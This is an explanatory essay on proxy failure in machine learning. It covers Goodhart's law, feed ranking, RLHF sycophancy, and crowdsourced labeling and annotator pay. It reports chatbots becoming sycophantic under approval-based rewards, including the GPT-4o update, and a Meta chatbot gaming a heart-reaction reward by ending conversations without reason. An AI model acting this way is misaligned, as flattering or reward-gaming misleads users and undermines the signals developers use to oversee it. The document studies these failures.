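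Selecting the highest-scoring items stops being benign if a few items have very large errors. If ten of the videos are replaced with clickbait that has a true value of 20 and a score of 150, the top ten are all clickbait, with an average value of 20, while the top 100 still average about 54. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated at the top. By its calculation, picking less than the top 14% can then be counterproductive even if the overall correlation is 0.99.

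*Embedded Agency* calls the bell-curve case regressional, and sudden reversals like the one in the clickbait case extremal. It also lists causal and adversarial mechanisms. In the causal case, a site that makes its "like" button bigger will get more likes without better posts, because likes don't cause quality. In the adversarial case, if likes bring in money, people will sell fake ones.

### A general account of proxy failure

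John and colleagues argue that this belongs to a pattern that also covers school tests, drug addiction and peacocks' tails. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats. In the paper's terms, the officials were the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the residents were the agents and tails were the proxy. On a video site, the company is the regulator and the videos are the agents. The videos can compete for clicks without intending anything because the site only has to select the ones that get the most.

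According to the paper, regulators can rarely do without a proxy because they can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence of an action, and need a single scale to rank their options consistently. Pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. This pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because regulators may themselves be subject to selection. For example, a company that rewards its staff for meeting useless targets may eventually go bankrupt.

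The journal published commentaries alongside the paper. In one, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu asks whose goal counts. Addiction is a failure for the person, but the brain's dopamine system is working as it should. The same objection applies to social media, where a feed that keeps people scrolling may fail them but suit the company's shareholders. John and colleagues reply that there is no one correct goal, and that proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents one has in mind. This is a fair answer, but it means that nobody can use their theory to judge whether a feed has failed without first deciding what the feed is for.

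Their reply to the commentaries also distinguishes open proxy failure, where the measure was poor to begin with, from closed proxy failure, where the measure gets worse because people or algorithms optimize for it. Medical costs were a poor measure of need before anyone trained a model on them, so their failure was mainly open, but clicks and approval can fail in both ways.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

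Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with its users' stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

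| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets than when the newest came first. But judged by what users said they wanted, the algorithm was barely better than sorting by date, and it was worse for political tweets. Users' choice to follow angry accounts can't explain the anger, because both sets of tweets reflected whom they followed.

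The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and someone who thinks a good feed should expose people to opposing views would find fault with this one. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without hostility, the timeline had much less hostility and no extra tweets from the reader's own side.

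Each person's third timeline drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a real site could probably do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Feedback loops make the long-term effect hard to judge. If writers had already learned to post what the algorithm promotes, the newest tweets were angrier too, and the comparison understates the algorithm's influence. But Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found that the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other side.

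### How approval trains a chatbot

Developers usually turn approval into training in two steps. Raters, who may be users or paid annotators, see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives a score to any answer. In the standard version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

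1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the second step, the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how the second step can magnify a bias from the first. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly the developers optimize for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before this training, and agreeing earns one point more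 than correcting the user, it will agree 54% of the time afterward with *β* at 1 and 76% with *β* at 2.

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, giving it more answers to choose from led to more agreement on these questions and more corrections on the others. Approval was therefore usually a useful guide to the truth, but on questions where it wasn't, stronger optimization made the chatbot worse. Because the researchers had told the model which side to take, the answers may differ from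 what a chatbot would normally write.

Raters may prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake because they share it or because a correction seems unkind. The second reason matters most when people ask about their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes one example from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intentions "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

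In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality. A developer who used those ratings as labels would train the chatbot to give the more harmful advice.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become far too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

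OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users.

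The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of label it had just added to training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings, which is a reason to give it more weight. OpenAI later called the decision wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavior problems even when the numbers look good.

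The case is weaker evidence about how much damage the ratings did, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and added newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that changed the ratings alone.

### Training for heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart people can add to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million requests from real users.

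| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot trained hardest for hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Both chatbots trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. According to the paper's introduction, it came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the drop in the helpfulness score.

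Before this experiment, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the team hadn't trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so the correlation couldn't establish what would happen once they did. It also measured only how well the scores predicted hearts. Han and colleagues found that their model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

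### Better signals and weaker optimization

One response is to ask people directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes adding surveys to a system that had ranked short videos by signals such as likes and watch time. Randomly chosen users rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that Meta's earlier signals identified videos of real interest with 48.3% precision, and that the new model reached 63.2%. More than a third of the videos the new model picks out still don't match the user's interests, and those that do can still be bad for the user.

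Another option is to wait for a later outcome. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, combines this idea with a survey that asks people whether they would come back to the platform for similar content. The answers predicted who returned the next day. But people also return to things they wish they could give up, and later outcomes are harder to trace to a particular video or answer. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but that may only show that people who already like a chatbot give more hearts.

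Developers can also combine several signals, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a weighted sum, a large gain in hearts can still make up for a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would permit a "bye" at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They hadn't tested this. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising during training. For the chatbot in the earlier example, that penalty would be exactly one point. They haven't tested their method either, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs.

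The remaining approach is to optimize less. The penalty for straying from the original chatbot does this, as does the quantilizer described in *Embedded Agency*, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In the example with ten clickbait videos, picking at random from the top 100 gives an average value of about 54, compared with 20 for the top ten. A developer couldn't choose the cutoff of 100 from the scores alone, because the top ten have higher scores. The developer would have to measure the true value of at least some of the videos.

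## Buying labels from low-paid annotators

Developers who can't find a usable label in records, tags or reactions can pay people to produce one. For two decades the best-known place to do this was Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon launched in 2005. Customers posted small tasks, such as labeling a photo or transcribing a recording, and workers around the world did them, often for a few cents each. Annotators have an advantage over hashtags and clicks because they answer the question the developer asks. But their answers depend on how the developer words the question and on whether they have the knowledge and time to answer it well.

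### Six hundred million seconds of clicking

ImageNet, the photo collection described earlier, is the classic example. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues wanted thousands of photos for each of tens of thousands of nouns. They typed each noun into several search engines and downloaded the results, most of which were wrong. For mammals, an average of 26% of the photos showed the right animal, and for walruses only 4% did.

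Somebody had to remove the rest. Li's slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010) estimate the work involved. With 40,000 nouns, 10,000 photos for each, three people to check every photo and a speed of two photos a second, it would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. According to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), the team had first tried using undergraduates. They also considered having software do part of the work, but thought that machine-made labels could be no better than the best algorithms of the time.

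Mechanical Turk provided enough annotators for ImageNet. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries worked on the dataset. It grew from no photos in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010.

### Asking about one category at a time

ImageNet's makers gave workers the definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of photos found by searching for that category, and asked which photos contained an example. This is much faster than having workers choose among thousands of categories for each photo. Some workers skipped the definitions, which matter when "keyboard" means a rack for hanging keys, so the team added a short quiz.

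*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that an independent group found 99.7% of the photos correctly labeled in a sample of mammal and vehicle categories. The ImageNet team then checked 1,500 photos from the test set of the standard 1,000-category version and found five labeling mistakes.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, got a very different result by also asking about other categories. They used image models to suggest other labels for 10,000 ImageNet photos, giving about 14 possible labels per photo. They then asked Mechanical Turk workers the original question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photos, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

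More than a fifth of the photos contained objects from several categories, so two labels could both be right. But workers also accepted several incompatible labels for photos in which they saw only one object. When a new group had to choose among the most plausible labels side by side, they picked far fewer. Their choice for the main object matched the official label in about 80% of the photos.

The 99.7% figure and the 80% figure can both be right because they measure different things. Someone who sees a small terrier and the question "Does this photo contain a Scotch terrier?" has little reason to say no, unless they know that the collection has 24 breeds of terrier. If the search engine returned the wrong breed, most workers would accept the photo, and a checker who got the same question probably would too. In such cases, the label comes from the search engine, and the annotator adds almost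 nothing.

The team's choice of categories made this worse. For example, workers saw overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and even the best models could distinguish some of the most confusing pairs only slightly better than chance. However, Tsipras and colleagues also used untrained annotators, so when their annotators disagreed with an official label, that doesn't prove the label is wrong. Sometimes the web page a photo came from named the breed correctly and the annotators couldn't recognize it.

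The instructions caused a second kind of drift by telling workers to ignore everything in a photo except the category in question. In 650 of the 2,156 photos with several objects, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the official label. For example, a photo might be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although a military uniform takes up most of the picture. Models still predicted the official label in many of these cases, probably because they had learned that a uniform in ImageNet often comes with that label. This improves their score on ImageNet but not their ability to identify the main object in a photo.

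### Making the task smaller

Requesters usually divide a job until each piece is simple and takes a predictable time. To put boxes around objects in ImageNet, one worker drew a single box, a second checked that it fitted, and a third checked whether every object had a box. A mistake in one step could be corrected in the next.

Dividing the questions themselves is riskier. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), another photo collection, had 91 categories, and asking about each one for every photo would have cost too much. Workers were first asked about broad groups, such as animals, and only a worwho saw an animal went on to mark cats, dogs and so on. A worker who overlooked a small bird in the background at the first step never got the question about birds. Eight workers labeled each photo to reduce such omissions, which used up some of the savings.

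Small tasks also give workers little room to express doubt. For *LSUN* (2015), a collection that people and software labeled together, workers moved through photos with the arrow keys, and the answer to each was "No" unless they changed it. This is quick when most photos are negative. But a "No" for the category "kitchen", for example, can mean that the worker looked and saw no kitchen, wasn't sure, or pressed the key too soon, and the developer can't tell which. *ImageNet* eventually let workers report problems with a category, for instance that nobody could picture it or that it needed an expert.

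The written rules settle some doubtful cases, which changes what the label means. LSUN treated an object printed in a magazine as absent, and did not accept a single visible wheel as enough evidence of a bicycle. ImageNet encouraged workers to accept objects that were partly hidden. A photo of a bicycle mostly hidden behind a car could therefore be a "yes" in one collection and a "no" in the other, even if the annotators for both were careful.

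### Setting a price and checking the work

Suppose a requester pays 5 cents for a page of 60 photos. At Li's speed of two photos a second, a worker finishes the page in 30 seconds and earns $6 an hour. A worker who reads the definition and rechecks the doubtful photos might take 90 seconds and earn $2 an hour. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that payment per task can encourage rushing for this reason. Hourly pay removes this incentive, although a firm that employs annotators may still set quotas.

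To keep out careless workers, requesters on Mechanical Turk could restrict a job to people who had, say, more than 95% of their past tasks approved, or give workers a test first. They could also plant questions whose answers they already knew. LSUN's workers began with 15 practice photos and could not continue past a wrong answer until they corrected it.

Planted questions are good at catching people who click at random but worse at catching honest confusion, because requesters tend to choose examples with clear answers. They can also do harm if the requester is confused. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) points out that telling a violin from a viola may take detailed knowledge. If a requester plants an image of a viola labeled "violin", annotators who recognize the viola will fail the test, while those who mistake it for a violin will pass.

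The requester approves or rejects each submission. On Mechanical Turk, workers earned nothing for rejected work, and each rejection lowered their approval rating, which could shut them out of later jobs. If the requester decides by comparing workers' answers, the safest answer is the one others are likely to give. An annotator who recognizes the rare breed then has a reason not to name it.

### What Mechanical Turk workers earned

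The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Their browser extension recorded when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. Only 4% of the workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The table shows how the hourly figure depends on what one counts.

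| What the figure describes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay for the time between accepting a task and submitting or giving it up | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| The same, counting time only once when tasks overlap | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| The same, adding gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 | $3.32 |
| What requesters paid for completed work | $4.57 | $11.58 |

The average requester paid a far higher hourly rate than the average worker earned, because the lowest-paying requesters posted most of the work. If nine requesters each post one task at $12 an hour and a tenth posts a thousand at $1 an hour, the average requester pays $10.90 an hour, but nearly every task pays $1. One requester in the data posted more than 400,000 tasks.

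Unpaid time explains much of the rest. Workers abandoned 13% of their tasks, which took up almost a third of the recorded hours. They did so because of broken pages, unclear instructions or reasons the extension couldn't record. Excluding the time spent on abandoned tasks would raise hourly pay by almost half. Rejection mattered much less. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of tasks with a known outcome, though some workers may have abandoned tasks for fear of rejection.

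Hara and colleagues' treatment of abandoned tasks probably makes their estimate too low. They discarded the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks as unreliable but kept all the abandoned ones. Half of the abandoned tasks lasted less than 29 seconds, while the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones account for most of the time. Some of those workers had probably left a page open. But the figures also leave out any search that lasted more than a minute, because the extension couldn't tell searching from resting, and this raises the estimate.

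Other estimates are much higher. A team at CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit people online, estimated that the typical worker earned about $7 an hour in 2019, working five to eight hours a week. Pay may have risen between the two estimates, but they also cover different workers. Half of the workers in the browser data had spent about six hours or less on recorded tasks and earned less than $12 in total. Beginners accept bad tasks, while workers who stay learn which requesters to avoid. Surveys are more likely to reach the workers who stayed. People who estimate their own hourly pay may also forget the tasks they abandoned.

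The gap matters for setting a fair price. A requester who times a task at six minutes and pays 70 cents is offering $7 an hour. If each hour of paid work comes with half an hour of searching and abandoned tasks, the worker makes $4.67 an hour. In a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), the lowest rate workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. However, 70% said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, so the respondents were probably better paid than most workers.

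### Annotation firms in Kenya and elsewhere

Many AI developers buy labels from firms that recruit and manage annotators. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes one such firm, Remotasks, a subsidiary of the American company Scale AI, whose clients have included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Annotators in the United States might earn $10 to $25 an hour, while Kenyans could earn as little as $2 for the same kind of work. Former Scale AI employees said pay also varied with how many annotators were available and how soon the client needed the data.

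New workers often had to complete long unpaid courses first. One annotator in Kenya regularly woke every few hours at night to look for tasks, because many appeared late and without warning. When Remotasks left Kenya, workers reported that it hadn't paid them for hours of completed work.

Some of these conditions could plausibly affect the labels. Workers in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers that returned unfinished tasks to the pool for someone else. Hard examples take longer, so timers rush workers most on the examples that need the most care. The annotators in Kenya often didn't know what their labels were for. One instruction concerned whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as clothing. The answer depends on whether the client wants to count garments or recognize fabric, but a code name like "Crab Generation" hid the client's identity.

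The material could be harmful too. Ninety-seven data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden in May 2024. They said they watched murder, child abuse and rape for less than $2 an hour, often for more than eight hours a day.

Krystal Kauffman took up Mechanical Turk work full-time after an illness, and in 2020 she began organizing for Turkopticon, the workers' own organization. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), she recalls requesters rejecting completed work in bulk and faulty software suspending accounts. Members of one household could lose their accounts for sharing an internet connection. Organizers took such complaints to Amazon. The United States still has no federal law designed to protect data workers, but a European Union directive, which covers sites that offer very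 small tasks, gave member states until December 2026 to regulate platform workers' employment status and the use of software to manage them.

### Whether higher pay produces better labels

Experiments only partly support the idea that people who earn $2 an hour will do careless work. In 2009, Mason and Watts varied pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers who earned more did more tasks but didn't do them better. Mason and Watts attributed this to people judging what their work is worth by what they are offered. Someone who gets 10 cents thinks the job is worth more than someone who gets 1 cent does, so neither feels generously paid. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying workers for reaching a quota produced better work, for less money, than paying for each item.

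Several later studies had similar results. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) cites one in which lower pay slowed recruitment but left data quality about the same. It also notes that most of the research it reviewed had found no link between pay and quality, though a smaller number of studies had found one.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) worked out why the results might differ. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. Others would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

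Both bonuses led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. The conditional bonus was cheaper, because not everyone earned it. Workers learned of the bonuses only after they had accepted the task, so the money couldn't have attracted better proofreaders, and the improvement must have come from the same kind of people working harder. But both differences were only just statistically significant, and tripling someone's pay to find 1.3 more mistakes out of 20 is expensive. The same $1.50 would hire three proofreaders at 50 cents each, who together would probably find more than one well-paid person.

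The experiment also tested the fear of rejection. Half the workers were guaranteed their 50 cents if they found at least one mistake, and the first was near the top of the article. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The risk of not being paid, which costs a requester nothing, improved accuracy about as much as an extra dollar did. This may help explain why low pay often seems harmless in experiments, since workers were already being careful to protect their income and approval ratings.

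Ho and colleagues then compared four kinds of task. Bonuses helped on tasks where people who spent longer also did better, such as proofreading, and had no effect where extra time made no difference. Higher pay won't help an annotator who can't tell a violin from a viola, because another ten seconds won't teach them the difference. Before raising pay, a developer can run a small trial to see whether slower workers give better answers.

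The effect of bonus size is harder to judge. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that larger bonuses alone did not improve effort or quality. But workers who did two similar tasks in a row did better if the bonus went up for the second one and worse if it went down. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the basic pay, so it may already have bought as much effort as workers could give. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it couldn't show whether bonuses helped at all.

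There is much less evidence on how pay changes who takes the job. Ho and colleagues showed some workers the higher pay before they accepted, and this made no difference to quality. But that was one short task on a site where people were used to low pay. Over months, better pay might keep experienced annotators who would otherwise leave. However, one worker in the 2023 survey said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them.

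None of these experiments tested pay at firms like Remotasks, where people label full-time under a timer, and counting missed spelling mistakes doesn't measure label bias. Low pay could produce labels that are accurate on average but wrong about a dialect that few annotators speak, if people who speak it can earn more elsewhere. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that pay was the main problem with ImageNet. A worker paid $30 an hour and asked the same question about a notebook computer would still accept a picture of a laptop. Showing that the labels are good also doesn't settle whether $2 an hour is an acceptable wage.

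### Language models and the end of Mechanical Turk

By 2023 some requesters were paying workers for answers that language models had produced. A study by researchers in Switzerland estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk writing task had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) applies the higher figure to the site's workers in general. That overgeneralizes, because pasting in a model's answer saves much more time on a writing task than on yes-or-no questions about photos.

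It is a serious problem when workers use a model to produce their labels. The requester pays for a human judgment and gets a model's guess, without knowing which model the worker used or what the worker asked it. The usual checks also become less useful, because a model can easily answer clear planted questions, and two workers who consult the same model will agree even when it is wrong.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and closed the site on September 30. It gave no specific reason, but *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that AI systems had taken over some of the simple data work the site was built for. Competition is another likely cause, since workers had been moving for years to rivals such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor. More than 500,000 people had registered over the site's lifetime, though far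 fewer were still active. Workers had about a month's notice, and Kauffman writes that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from other workers. Some insurance and travel companies still depended on the site and had to find a replacement in the same month.

Demand for labels has still grown. The Next Web reports that the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks at a few cents each. A hospital supplier might want doctors to label scans, and a chatbot company might want lawyers to judge legal answers. One reason for the change is that models have improved, and annotators who can't tell which of two answers is better can't teach a model to prefer it. As early as 2020, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were almost as likely to accept the best image models' predictions as ImageNet's own labels.

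Expertise doesn't guarantee good pay or correct labels. Privacy International found rates of $23 an hour for expert Finnish speakers and $5.64 for expert Bulgarian writers. Practicing radiologists make errors in about 3–5% of their readings, according to a review cited in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021). Specialists are also limited to the answers the developer allows. A radiologist who may answer only "cancer" or "no cancer" can't record that a scan is too blurred to read.

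### Papers that don't say who made the labels

Readers could judge some of these risks if researchers described how they got their labels, but many don't. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) audited 164 papers, mostly on sorting tweets with machine learning, and found 74 in which researchers had collected new labels from people. The 2021 audit did the same for a random sample of 200 papers from across the sciences and humanities and found 45 with new human labels.

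| Missing from the paper | Tweets, 74 papers | All fields, 45 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 24% | 42% |
| Whether they had written instructions | 47% | 49% |
| Whether they had any training | 85% | 84% |
| Whether more than one person labeled the same item | 46% | 69% |

Eleven of the papers on tweets used paid workers from sites like Mechanical Turk, and none reported what the workers earned. In the broader sample, no paper reported paying its annotators money. Ten gave the annotators authorship, because the researchers had labeled the data themselves. Four described their annotators as volunteers, and the other 31 gave no information about compensation.

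A paper may omit details about work that was done well. Conference papers have strict page limits, and in the broader sample they gave less information than journal articles did. Researchers in a field with standard methods may also follow them without saying so. The papers in that sample date from 2013 to 2018, before several proposals for documenting datasets had time to spread, so reporting may have improved since.

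The audits were annotation projects too, and Geiger and colleagues described theirs in full. For the second audit, students worked for course credit and trained for four weeks on 40 practice papers. At least four of them then read each paper independently and met every week to discuss their answers. Before those discussions, they all gave the same answer only 48% of the time on average. Most disagreements arose because one student had missed a sentence that another had found, which nobody would have noticed with a single annotator for each paper. The student who had missed the sentence usually changed their answer.

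## Combining annotators' answers and measuring the remaining error

The students who audited papers for Geiger and colleagues could settle their disagreements in a weekly meeting, but a developer with a million photos needs a rule for combining several people's answers into one label. The simplest is a majority vote. Whether it is more accurate than a single person's answer depends on how accurate the annotators are and whether they make the same mistakes.

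Suppose each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority answer from three annotators is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), which is 89.6% of the time in total. With five annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, so five cheap answers can match one from an expert who is right 94% of the time.

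The gain is much smaller if annotators share a misunderstanding. Suppose they all misread the same 10% of the items and are each right 80% of the time on the others. A majority of five then gets 94.2% of the other items right, or about 85% of all items, and adding more annotators cannot raise the total above 90%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

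ImageNet contains errors of this kind. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo labeled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, so more votes from ordinary annotators would probably not have fixed the label. The team confirmed the species by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite a finding that, for fine distinctions like this one, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

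### Weighting annotators without an answer key

Majority voting gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. Planted questions can reveal who is careful, but somebody has to know the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without any known answers. They had patient records in mind, where the true answer may never be available. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label how bored or engaged people looked in videos, breaks it into steps like these:

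1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each annotator's error rates.
3. Recompute the labels, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The error rates for each annotator go into a table called a confusion matrix. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) defines it, the table holds the probability of each answer for each possible true label, so it can record that someone recognizes dogs well but often calls wolves dogs. In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is *k* is proportional to

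*p*(*k*) × *q*₁(*k*) × *q*₂(*k*) × …,

where *p*(*k*) is the share of all items with label *k*, and each *q*(*k*) is the probability that one annotator would give the answer they gave if *k* were true.

For example, annotators A, B and C each say whether 10,000 photos show a wolf. Half of the photos do, and each annotator misses a wolf as often as they report one that isn't there. All three agree on 4,500 photos. A disagrees with the other two on 1,300 photos, B on 2,100 and C on 2,100. If the majority were always right, A would be right on 87% of the photos and B and C on 79% each. The table shows how these estimates then change.

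| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and of C | Probability that A is right when B and C both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 47% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

From round 7 onward, the method overrules the majority on all 1,300 photos where A stands alone. The final figure of 62% is 0.081 (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) divided by the sum of 0.081 and 0.049 (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7). Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in their abstract, and the table shows why it is slow. If the final estimates are correct, a majority vote gets 86.8% of the labels right and the method gets 90%.

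How often each pair of annotators agrees gives a clue to A's accuracy. A agrees with B on 6,600 photos and with C on 6,600, but B and C agree with each other on only 5,800. That pattern makes sense if A is usually right and B and C make separate mistakes.

Agreement between annotators is a clue to their accuracy only if they make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the method's key assumption, meaning that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. If C had copied B, the two would agree on every photo, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 100% and A's at only 66%.

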